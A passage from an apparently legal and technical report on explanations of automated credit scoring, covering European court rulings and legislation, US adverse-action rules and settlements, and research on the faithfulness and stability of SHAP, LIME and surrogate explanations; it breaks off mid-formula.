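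German appeal courts have also been strict. The OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) holds that an abstract risk of a score influencing someone is not enough, and the OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring ohne Darlegung einer maßgeblich auf dem Score* (2025) holds that the claimant must identify a decision that rested decisively on the score. Courts of first instance have tended to be more generous, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. A court in Bamberg, for example, inferred the score's importance from its commercial use and from letters the banks had written. The Court of Justice may get another chance to settle the matter, since Kellner and Legath (2025) report in *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring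 (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* that a court has sent it further questions about automated scoring.

The strict approach follows the wording of the GDPR, but it requires customers to show that the score was decisive before they can get an explanation. A customer refused without reasons may need that explanation to find out that the score was decisive. The regional court in Bayreuth resolved this fairly in April 2025. The claimant had to show that a company had asked for her score and then turned her down. The court then presumed that the score had been decisive, because companies don't usually pay for information they ignore, and left it to the agency to prove otherwise. This is compatible with the Austrian ruling, which requires a finding about the particular decision but does not prevent a court from reaching it by presumption.

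When the same company runs the software and makes the decision, the dispute is more likely to be about whether a human took part. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that the review was more than symbolic. It also treated automated processes such as ride allocation and Ola's fraud scoring as decisions that the drivers were entitled to have explained. The companies did not have to reveal their full algorithms, but they had to disclose the main factors and their role in the decisions, and could not withhold this information on grounds of trade secrecy. These rulings came before *CK* and concern the original systems rather than surrogates. They make it harder for a company to avoid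 explaining a decision by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes.

Explaining an unlawful decision does not make it lawful. In a 2025 decision published by the privacy group noyb (2025), the Datenschutzbehörde held that a credit agency had breached Article 22 by automatically calculating a "RiskIndicator" for a consumer and passing it on, in a case that also involved an energy supplier. The agency owed the consumer full information as well.

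### What an explanation looked like in Bayreuth and Wiesbaden

The most precise order so far is in the LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). A woman had applied to several banks for consumer loans, mostly of €2,500 to €3,000, and all of them refused. Relying on paragraph 62 of the *CK* judgment, the court ordered the credit agency to list, for each of 19 enquiries, the score it had sent, the data it had used, and the score that would have resulted without each item of data.

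This method works on the original model and needs no surrogate. The court also anticipated a problem with it. Suppose a model deducts 10 points from anyone with at least one unpaid bill, and an applicant with two unpaid bills scores 85. Removing only one bill would leave her score unchanged, so neither seems to matter, although together they lower her score by 10 points. The order therefore requires the agency to group similar items that make no difference individually and to give the score without the whole group. It does not cover dissimilar items with the same effect, such as an unpaid bill and a recent change of address, either of which triggers a single deduction.

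Unlike SHAP values, these figures don't add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average. The applicant in the earlier example had a refusal probability of 0.90, which would have been 0.30 without her income and 0.50 without her debts. The two differences, 0.60 and 0.40, add up to 1.00, although her probability was only 0.70 above the average. They are still true statements about the model, and probably more useful to her than a neat division of the 0.70. But it is not always clear how to calculate a score "without" an item. An unpaid bill can simply be left out, but if the model requires the length of time someone has had a bank account, another figure must be substituted, and the result depends on which one is chosen. The court did not say which to use.

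The judge thought a list of changed scores would protect both sides, because it would help the woman avoid whatever was harming her rating without letting anyone rebuild the system. The judge reasoned that she could do nothing with a formula, but competitors might. The agency had announced that it would give comparable information in future. The court awarded her €3,000 for the feeling of powerlessness she had described, although it thought the banks would quite likely have refused her anyway.

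On 19 November 2025, the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden decided the case that had led to the SCHUFA ruling. In 2018 SCHUFA had given a woman seeking a €5,000 loan a score of 85.96 percent, which the bank classed as a "significantly increased to high risk". She had no record of missed payments. The data protection commissioner for Hesse had accepted SCHUFA's standard description of its scores as sufficient. The court disagreed and ordered the commissioner to intervene, but let him decide how. In its press release, as reported in the IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), the court stressed that SCHUFA must give an individual account of the procedure it actually applied, but need not disclose the algorithm.

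According to PPC Land, the judgment requires SCHUFA to rank the factors by their influence on this woman's score, say how changes in her data would have altered it, explain why those factors predict repayment, and state whether it used data about her neighbourhood. SCHUFA must also explain why 85.96 percent counted as a high risk. This was partly because it had built the score specially for a loan product that attracted riskier borrowers. A list of each factor's contribution to the score would not have shown her that, because it leaves out how the lender interprets the result. The court allowed an appeal.

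A surrogate could produce the ranking, but its error might exceed the effect of a single factor. SCHUFA can compute the altered scores by running the real model, provided it has kept the 2018 version.

### Germany's section 37a and SCHUFA's new score

Germany has since changed its law on credit scoring. The official gazette published the new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act on 18 May 2026, and it has applied since 20 November (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). Section 37a bars agencies from using age, sex, names, address data, social network data and payments into and out of bank accounts (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*, 2026). The expert's list in CK's case had begun with her date of birth, address and sex.

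Anyone who produces a score must, on request, tell the person scored which personal data and criteria they used, how they weighted the most influential criteria against each other, how meaningful the individual score is, and who received it. As worded, this duty does not depend on a refusal, so a person in Germany can ask without first proving that the score was decisive. The duty also goes further than the ruling of the Bayreuth court, which had refused to order disclosure of how meaningful a score is because a probability is a probability. Someone arguing with a bank benefits from knowing whether a score of 86 percent is based on many similar borrowers or very few.

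The requirement to give weights suits a points system better than a complex model. A neural network has no single weight for "unpaid bills", so an agency that used one would have to calculate weights for the letter, probably with SHAP or a surrogate. Section 37a does not require it to say how it calculated them or how faithful they are to the model. Bordt and colleagues warned that these methods leave room for choice, so an agency could comply with Section 37a and still pick the weights that suited it. It would also have to meet the *CK* standard whenever the GDPR right applied.

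Another gap is that the agency must keep the information for only one year. The Wiesbaden case took more than seven years from the refusal to the judgment. The text also does not mention keeping a working copy of the model.

The same law also puts duties on lenders. When a credit check for an ordinary consumer loan includes automated processing, the applicant can ask the lender to have a person step in and to explain the check clearly, including the logic of the processing and its effect on the decision. The lender must tell refused applicants that it used automated processing. If it refused them because of an agency's report, it must also tell them which categories of data the agency considered. The check only has to include automated processing, so a lender can't avoid the duty to explain by pointing to the employee who signed the decision letter.

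SCHUFA has moved towards a readable model, the option Rudin would prefer. Huertas dates the change to 17 March 2026 in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. PPC Land reports that the new score uses 12 criteria instead of a pool of more than 250, and that each has published points that people can add up themselves. The Wiesbaden judges had already used the announcement of this system against SCHUFA, because they saw no good reason to keep an old score secret when the company was about to publish the new one.

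Complaints have continued since SCHUFA published the points. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv, 2026) analysed cases that people brought to advice centres between March and May 2026. Some reported that their score had dropped sharply with the switch to the new model although their finances and payment habits had not changed, and that SCHUFA did not always give a concrete reason when asked. The cases can't show how common these problems are, because people with no complaint don't visit an advice centre. But as with Idaho's care budgets, explaining such a drop requires a comparison with the old model, which SCHUFA never published.

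### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions based on the output of an AI system that the Act lists as high-risk, such as one used for credit scoring, recruitment or access to public benefits. Critical infrastructure systems are also on the list, but Article 86 excludes them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

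Article 86 covers decisions that are not fully automated, including those where a bank employee actually read the applicant's file alongside the score. But it may require less explanation than *CK*. An employer could perhaps comply by saying that the software had ranked an applicant in the bottom tenth and that the employer interviewed only the top half, without explaining the ranking. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so cases like CK's remain under the GDPR.

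Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the duties for the listed high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not in the chapter with those duties, so on a literal reading it already applies. But that chapter also contains the rules for which systems count as high-risk, and a company can argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until those rules take effect. Until a court decides the point, someone who wants an explanation of an automated refusal can more safely rely on Article 15 of the GDPR.

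## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since 1976 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, has entitled people who are refused credit to the specific reasons. They do not first have to prove that a score was decisive, as claimants under the GDPR often do. Some lenders now work out those reasons with SHAP or LIME. A limited search found no court ruling on whether such reasons satisfy the Act, but a federal regulator has addressed post-hoc explanations directly, and a state settlement concerned a model that generated a lender's reasons.

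### What the letter must contain

Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Act, requires a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses credit must give its principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It cannot state only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the rule, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender with a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out a principal one because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must include it in the letter.

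The rule otherwise requires little. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary does not fix the number of reasons a lender must give, but it advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

The letter must also cover reasons that don't come from the model. If a lender automatically refuses anyone who has been bankrupt, the letter has to give the bankruptcy as a reason. A SHAP analysis of the model would miss this reason, because the lender applies the rule separately.

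### From a model to a reason

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) describes how lenders derive the reasons in a refusal letter from a model. Lenders first identify the inputs that raised the applicant's predicted risk most, compared with some reference point. They then translate those inputs into standard phrases such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". A model might have separate inputs for mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, and the letter might combine them into one reason.

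The choice of reference point can change the reasons even when the model is simple enough to read. Suppose a score deducts 1 point for each percentage point of the card limit that the applicant is using, and adds 2 points for each year in the current job and 3 for each year of credit history. The contribution of an input is then

contribution = points per unit × (applicant's value − reference value)

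SHAP gives the same numbers for a score like this if it treats the inputs as independent. The applicant uses 50 percent of her card limit, has been in her job for one year, and has four years of credit history.

| Input | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Contribution | Average of approved applicants | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 50 | 45 | −5 | 25 | −25 |
| Years in job | 1 | 6 | −10 | 7 | −12 |
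| Years of credit history | 4 | 7 | −9 | 7 | −9 |
| Total | | | −24 | | −46 |

Her main problem is short employment when she is compared with all applicants, but card use when she is compared with approved applicants. Both calculations are correct, and in each the contributions of the inputs add up to the gap between her score of −36 and the reference group's average. A letter with three reasons would list all three inputs either way. But when a model has hundreds of inputs and the letter has room for four, the choice of reference group can determine which ones the letter lists.

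The commentary allows a lender to compare the applicant with all applicants, or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. A lender that uses the average of all approved applicants is relying on this last option. The commentary does not require the lender to tell the applicant which comparison it made.

Neither ranking shows what she should do next. If the pass mark is 0, she needs 36 more points. She could get them by cutting her card use from 50 to 14 percent, but through employment alone, it would take another 18 years. The comparison with all applicants therefore puts a reason she can do little about first. This doesn't breach Regulation B, which requires the principal reasons, not advice.

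In *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a set of slides for insurance regulators, Sheh (2026) describes SHAP as giving "an" explanation rather than "the" explanation, because it only observes how a model responds to hypothetical inputs. That is fair, but looking inside the model would not always settle which reason came first. In the example, anyone can read the three weights, and two answers are still defensible.

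### Circular 2022-03 and its withdrawal

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB said that lenders may not use a model so complicated that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. A lender that fails to give such reasons cannot defend itself by saying that it does not understand the model.

The passage most relevant to surrogates is an endnote in the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). The CFPB acknowledged there that some lenders use post-hoc explanations, which "approximate models". It said lenders "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations", and that this may not be possible with less interpretable models. It did not say what validation would involve or how accurate an approximation had to be.

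The circular also explained why accuracy matters, quoting *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), in which a federal appeals court identified the duty's two goals as consumer protection and education. Lenders who have to explain themselves are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reason can improve their finances or correct a mistake, but a false reason defeats both goals.

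On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew Circular 2022-03 along with 66 other guidance documents, including Circular 2023-03 on the proper use of its sample refusal forms. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB explained that it wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it would not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them. The notice contains no specific criticism of what Circular 2022-03 said about post-hoc explanations.

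The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself with a final rule on April 22, 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test", stated that ECOA does not recognise liability for disparate impact, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted lending programmes for particular groups. It takes effect on July 21, 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that fair housing groups and two companies sued in May to overturn the rule. One of the companies had taken part in the FinRegLab tests described below.

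These changes leave the duty to give reasons in force. In 2025, however, the CFPB withdrew the document that explicitly said lenders must validate approximations. The better view is that they still must, because a lender that has never checked its surrogate cannot know whether the reasons it sends out are accurate. But a challenger now has to argue this from the regulation and the commentary, and a lender can cite the withdrawal in response.

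### Testing the tools on 3,000 refused applicants

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, studied whether lenders can validate such reasons, working with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford and using credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. The team built four models to predict default. Two were simple (a logistic regression and a small neural network) and two used hundreds of inputs (a combination of decision trees and a larger neural network). The team then selected 3,000 credit card applicants whose predicted chance of default was above 10 percent under the decision-tree model, and treated them as refused.

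For each refusal, five companies that sell explanation tools each named four inputs as the drivers. The researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. They tested whether the named inputs had mattered to the model, which they called "fidelity" but is closer to what this report calls faithfulness.

The first test looked for another applicant who was as similar as possible on the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse this neighbour too. The second test changed the four inputs, as far as possible in the applicant's favour, and ran the model again to see whether it would now approve. The averages were:

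| Method | Complex models: neighbours approved | Complex models: approved after changes | Logistic regression: neighbours approved | Logistic regression: approved after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, inputs that raised the risk most (4 tools) | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Four inputs chosen at random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

Lower scores are better in the first test, and higher scores are better in the second. On the complex models, SHAP did far better than chance, while LIME was often little better than picking inputs at random. Changing the inputs that LIME identified raised the predicted risk slightly on average. LIME did much better on the logistic regression, where it beat SHAP in the second test. Blattner and Spiess suggest this may be because LIME relies on linear approximations.

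Two further SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their contribution, whether it raised or lowered the risk. On the complex models, the share of approved neighbours averaged about 19 percent for these two, against 4 percent for the tools that counted only harmful contributions. The ranking rule is an obvious thing for an opposing expert to check, because a tool that ignores direction can cite a long credit history as a reason for refusal when it helped the applicant.

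The first test would not catch a tool that gave the north branch as the reason instead of the northern postcodes, but the second would. Blattner and Spiess also compared the inputs each tool identified with the inputs most closely correlated with them. On the complex models, changing the inputs identified by the better SHAP tools always reduced the predicted risk by more than changing the correlated inputs did. For LIME, this was true only 56 percent of the time.

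Even good tools gave different reasons for refusing the same applicant. When two of the better SHAP tools explained the same refusal by the same complex model, they shared an average of 1.8 of the four inputs each listed. Pairs of LIME tools shared an average of 0.3. Sorting the inputs into broader categories, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, raised agreement among the better SHAP tools to about 2.3 out of four. Some of the disagreement was therefore about which of several similar inputs to name, and a refusal letter might describe those inputs in the same words.

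The reasons also depended heavily on the model. When the same SHAP method explained the two complex models' predictions for the same applicant, the lists of reasons overlapped by only 30 percent, although both models predicted the same thing from the same data. The models were not surrogates of one another, but the result suggests that an expert who tries to explain a lender's secret model by building a similar one may get different reasons than the same method would produce for the lender's own model.

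The companies' second task was to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, their suggestions worked for 80 percent of applicants, with an average of eight changes each. For the decision trees, they worked for 36 percent, with an average of 62 changes, and for the larger neural network, 27 percent, with an average of 137. One tool succeeded for 98 percent of applicants on the decision trees but needed an average of 235 changes per person. Many of the suggested changes were also larger than any the researchers had seen over a year in the data. So a counterfactual explanation can be useless to the applicant even if it is true of the original model.

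Blattner and Spiess do not think this counts against complex models, since a simple model may ignore many of the ways people become better borrowers. But it does count against trying to explain a complex model in four short phrases. Changing the four inputs named by the better SHAP tools still left 87 percent of applicants without approval. Many of these applicants were far from the approval threshold, and the researchers kept the changes within the range of the data, so the four inputs could still have been the most important ones, even though they were only a small part of the model.

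The study does not show how accurate actual letters are. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs, so they could not test the translation into standard phrases. The models had also not gone through the checks a lender would run. Because there was no agreed list of true reasons to compare the answers with, Blattner and Spiess could show that some tools were better than others, or better than chance, but not that any tool had found the right four reasons.

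### The Earnest settlement

On July 10, 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circular, Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest Operations for $2.5 million. The settlement covered several allegations, including that Earnest's lending model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that the company gave inaccurate reasons for refusing credit, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025).

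Earnest's employees had to choose reasons for a refusal from a drop-down menu. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that versions of the menu lacked some of the educational inputs the models used, such as the applicant's type of degree and the average default rate at their college. When the real reason was missing, employees picked another. Under Regulation B, a lender cannot comply by ticking the closest reason on a form.

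Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically. According to the allegations, it sometimes produced no specific reason, and an employee then had to work out, "without insight" into the answer, why the lending model had refused the application. The settlement does not specify whether the model that generated the reasons was a surrogate, or used SHAP or another method. The problem is still closely comparable to that of surrogate explanations, because a second system was supposed to explain the first system's decisions, and a person had to guess when it failed.

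Earnest denied breaking the law, and no judge ruled on the allegations, so the settlement is not a precedent. Its terms still set the most demanding standard for stated reasons in the American material. Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for lending, and must make it possible to validate each reason in every letter. High average fidelity, such as the 94 percent of the lender's tree, would not be enough.

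The company must also keep an inventory of its models, with their parameters and the dates it used them, and record the inputs and prediction for each application. It must keep documentation of each automated decision for four years. These records would give an investigator much of what they need to recalculate a decision, which Houston's teachers could not do.

The limited search found no other case from 2025 or 2026 about inaccurate reasons for refusing credit. A much larger settlement from August 2026 concerned inaccurate scores, which can cause a refusal, rather than the reasons given afterward. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) reports that a coding error at a credit reporting agency allegedly changed some of the scores it sent over about three weeks in 2022. The plaintiffs sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires such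 agencies to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy.

### Who can challenge a reason, and with what proof

Refused applicants can sue under ECOA. State attorneys general can also act. In Earnest's case, Massachusetts treated inaccurate reasons as an unfair and deceptive practice under its own consumer law. When the CFPB announced in 2025 that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require, it pointed out that the states, the Federal Trade Commission and the bank regulators had overlapping powers.

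Under the wording of the regulation and commentary, a challenger need only show that the stated reasons were too vague, named a factor the lender had not scored, or omitted a principal reason, not that the applicant deserved the loan. An applicant seeking compensation would have a harder time, because she would have to show that the false reason caused her a loss even though the model had refused her anyway.

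An error is easiest to prove when the letter names something the model never receives, because a list of the model's inputs would be enough. If the model receives the input but doesn't use it, as with the branch, an expert would have to change that input and rerun the original model.

An omitted reason is harder to prove, because the commentary accepts two reference points. Suppose the lender compares the applicant in the worked example with all approved applicants and gives card use as the only reason in its letter. If applicants who just reached the pass mark of 0 have averages of 35, 7 and 7, her contributions relative to them are −15, −12 and −9. Card use still comes first, so the lender has a good defence. But if their averages are 44, 10 and 8, the contributions are −6, −18 and −12. Both accepted comparisons then put short employment first and card use last, so she has a strong claim.

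She can't tell any of this from the letter. She would need disclosure of the points and the averages and, for a complex model, the version of the model used to refuse her, the reference group and the explanation tool's settings. A protective order could cover all of it. Her expert should also change related inputs together, such as all those about late mortgage payments. Changing only one of several hundred inputs may barely move the prediction, even when the stated reason is accurate.

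Suing over a false reason may become more useful if the 2026 rule survives. On the CFPB's reading of ECOA, an applicant whose lender relies on postcodes can no longer win by showing that this disadvantages one ethnic group without justification. But if the refusal letter falsely gave the branch as the reason, the applicant could still sue over the letter without proving anything about the lender's motives or how other groups fared.

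## How far LIME and SHAP explanations can vary

An applicant who sues over a false reason for her refusal will probably face an expert who relies on a LIME or SHAP analysis. She could reasonably accept that analysis if any competent expert would have reached much the same result. Researchers have tested whether this holds for surrogate and other post-hoc explanations, though no court is known to have considered their experiments in a ruling. The best-known results date from before 2025, and newer work has identified several separate causes of variation, some of which are easy to control.

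### One decision, many explanations

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, where the parties' interests conflict. A developer debugging a medical program can try several methods and learn from each, whereas a bank that expects a lawsuit can use the same freedom to send the applicant whichever explanation is hardest to contest.

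A 2022 study examined how much choice a bank has in explaining a decision. The researchers trained a model to predict from 12 facts in US census records whether someone earned over $50,000, then used four methods to explain its prediction for one person. SHAP gave a large weight to age, while DiCE, a method based on counterfactuals, ranked capital gains highest. On German credit data with 20 inputs, the researchers found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for every applicant.

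The researchers also used SHAP to explain different models. A linear regression and a random forest, both trained to predict the progress of diabetes, agreed on 94 percent of cases, but SHAP could explain them differently even for a patient on whom they agreed. In another test, one breast cancer model was right 96 percent of the time, and another, trained on random answers, was right 36 percent of the time. SHAP's explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, so an explanation can evidently look sensible even when the model is useless.

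Most of these comparisons concern particular people, so they show what can happen rather than how often it does. A bank could manipulate an explanation, but it may not need to if it can choose among respectable methods, settings and reference points.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that there is no single true reason for a complicated model's decision. This is convincing when several inputs contributed and the methods differ only in how much weight they give each one. But some explanations are still wrong, such as one that attributes a refusal to the north branch when the model based it on the postcode.

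They also think that testing explanations achieves little. An examiner has to query the model to find out whether the explanations relate to it at all. But if she can query the model, she doesn't need the explanations, because she can look for discrimination directly in its decisions. If no explanation is uniquely right, she could not prove that the bank had picked the wrong one, even with the source code and training data.

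This argument suits a regulator better than a refused applicant. A regulator mainly wants to know how the model treats people, which the bank's explanations show only indirectly. Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, similarly advise against relying on such methods alone to guarantee fairness under EU non-discrimination law. But an applicant may be suing because the bank gave her a false reason, and then she has to test the explanation itself.

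### Measuring disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

The researchers turned the interviewees' ideas of disagreement into six measures. Four of them compare the top inputs in two lists. Suppose one method lists income (against the applicant), debts (against) and age (in her favour), in that order, and another lists debts, income and age, all against her.

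| Measure | What counts as a match | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | The input is in both lists | 3 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | It is in both, with the same direction | 2 of 3 |
| Rank agreement | It is in both, at the same position | 1 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | It is in both, with the same direction and position | 0 of 3 |

The other two measures, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare the order of any set of inputs the user selects. An expert could truthfully describe these two lists as identical or as completely different, depending on the measure, so an opponent should ask which measure a claim that "the methods agree" is based on.

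Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how steeply a model's output changes with each input. One set of models were surrogates of COMPAS. They predicted whether it would rate a defendant as high or low risk, and matched its rating for 82 to 84 percent of defendants. On the neural network in this set, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for some defendants, so inputs near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally worse on credit data with 20 inputs, and worse still on news articles. On photographs, though, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95 percent of their top features when both worked with the same large patches of the image.

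Some of the higher agreement figures for COMPAS mean little because each list contained five of only seven inputs. Any two lists had to share at least three inputs, and two random lists would share 71 percent of their inputs on average.

Some of the disagreement is also legitimate, because the methods measure different things. If a score adds 3 points for each year in a job, its gradient for that input is 3 for everyone. SHAP, treating the inputs as independent, gives the input zero for someone with the average number of years. Both results are correct, but when a refusal letter names an input or leaves it out, the applicant can't tell which measure the lender used.

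The researchers also showed pairs of explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. When Kernel SHAP was one of two conflicting explanations, participants chose it two-thirds of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky in a dispute, because it may favour an explanation that cites the branch over one that cites the postcode.

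This survey is often quoted as finding that 86 percent of practitioners have no principled way to settle a disagreement between explanations. That figure represents 12 of the 14 respondents who had met the problem in their own work. Seven of the 12 used personal rules of thumb and five had no answer. The other two respondents suggested using a measure such as fidelity.

Agreement between explanation methods is not strong evidence that the explanations are correct. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of agreement as something developers can adjust while training a model. An expert who cites two matching explanations should therefore be ready to say whether the developers trained the model to make them match.

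### A decisive input that scores zero

In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) make the more basic complaint that even perfectly calculated SHAP values can be misleading. In an example with the same structure as one of theirs, a lender gives each applicant a score and approves those with at least 55.

| | Long-standing account | New account |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 50 | 50 |
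| No missed payment | 60 | 20 |

An applicant with a missed payment and a long-standing account scores 50, so the lender refuses her. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average score is 45, and SHAP divides the 5-point gap between the two features. Knowing only about the missed payment raises the expected score from 45 to 50, and adding the account then changes nothing. Knowing only about the account raises it from 45 to 55, and adding the missed payment then lowers it by 5. Averaging over the two orders gives the missed payment a contribution of (5 − 5) / 2 = 0 and the account (0 + 10) / 2 = 5.

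The account made no difference to this applicant's score, which would have been 50 even with a new account. Without the missed payment, she would have scored 60 and got the loan. A lender that took its reasons from these SHAP values would find no factor that counted against her.

Marques-Silva and colleagues trace the problem to v(S), the expected output given the known inputs S. Because it is an average, the scores of people who never missed a payment affect the attributions of someone who did. To fix this, they keep Shapley's rule but set v(S) to 1 if the inputs in S guarantee the output whatever the other inputs are, and to 0 otherwise. In the example, the missed payment alone guarantees a score of 50 and the account does not, so the missed payment gets 1 and the account gets 0. With this definition, an input irrelevant to the person's result always gets 0.

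SHAP's calculation is correct here, since the two movements for the missed payment cancel out. But an applicant who asks why the lender refused her wants to know what determined her result, and the repaired score shows this better.

The repair is harder to apply to a large model, because checking every possible combination of the other inputs takes too long. The practical version, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of cases, so it can again give credit to an input the model doesn't use. In the lender's 1,000 files, the northern postcodes and the north branch always occur together, and either one is enough to guarantee a refusal. The repaired score would give each of them one half, although the model ignores the branch.

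Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the input rankings from SHAP with those from nuSHAP, their own new score, on 11 datasets. They used a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top inputs. The average similarity was 0.84 on a small dataset with four inputs, 0.37 on census records and 0.05 on a dataset with 85 inputs. The researchers go too far in treating the low figures as proof that SHAP misleads people in practice, because their standard of comparison was their own score. The two-input example is a much better reason to doubt a SHAP value of zero, and anyone who can query the model can check such a value.

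### What stays the same when an expert repeats the analysis

LIME and Kernel SHAP both sample at random, so they can give different explanations for the same prediction. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this noise before looking at other causes of variation. Patel took a random forest trained on census records and explained its predictions for 120 people several times. LIME was about five times as noisy as SHAP, but both were fairly steady. Between two runs, the share of the explanation attributed to age typically moved by 0.4 percentage points with LIME and 0.1 with SHAP, and the typical person's top three inputs stayed the same.

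The way a lender records its data can matter more. Patel replaced people's exact ages with the midpoint of an age band before passing them to the same model. With three bands of equal width, the share that SHAP attributed to age typically moved by 5 percentage points, 59 times the noise. The model's decision changed for only 5.8 percent of people, and the top three inputs again typically stayed the same. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), by Hwang, Bell and colleagues, had already shown that such choices affect SHAP, but Patel found no comparison in the paper with LIME or with SHAP's own noise.

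An expert can therefore more safely testify that age was among the three main inputs than that it accounted for 12 percent of the score. But Patel used only one dataset and one type of model, and some of the variation was real because the age bands changed the model's input.

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reports that SHAP was generally more stable than LIME, while DiCE was sometimes close to a random baseline. Stability also depends on the model being explained. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), LIME's stability score on German credit data was 0.79 for a random forest but 0.64 for LightGBM, another model built from decision trees. The results in *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) were much less favourable. On a neural network trained on bank and home-equity credit data, LIME and SHAP both scored below 0.50, the study's threshold for rating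 a method highly unstable, and the study left both out of its combined explanations.

These studies measure stability in different ways, so their scores are not comparable. An expert who calls SHAP stable should specify whether they mean stable across repeated runs, across ways of recording the data or across similar applicants.

Random noise is the easiest of these problems to fix. In their 2022 experiments, Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations no longer changed significantly, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement they found. An opponent can ask the lender's expert to increase the number of samples in the same way.

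### Limits on the error of a local explanation

How much an explanation reveals also depends on the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that common local explanations are uninformative about a model's behaviour unless one can assume something about the model. For example, SHAP is informative about shallow decision trees. This supports Rudin's preference for simple models.

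Two of the four researchers behind the 2022 criticism, Bordt and von Luxburg, have since helped develop a constructive proposal. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues suggest that whoever provides an explanation should also state where it holds. In their sample card, they advise a refused applicant to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks. The advice still holds if she saves more, but only as long as she does not open a checking account, and a change of job might alter the result.

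For SHAP, the card plots the values for the 50 most similar people and reports how the original model's prediction changes when each person's age changes. The plot alone can suggest the wrong direction for age's effect on the prediction. In one medical example, SHAP values for age rose from younger to older patients, but the model's predicted risk for the patient in question fell when only that patient's age was increased. The patient's other SHAP values can also change with age, and a plot of the values for age omits those changes.

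Günther and colleagues also prove a limit on the error of a local surrogate. Let f be the original model and g an additive surrogate, in which each of d inputs makes its own separate contribution. Within a chosen group of similar people,

average of (f(x) − g(x))² ≤ d² · ε

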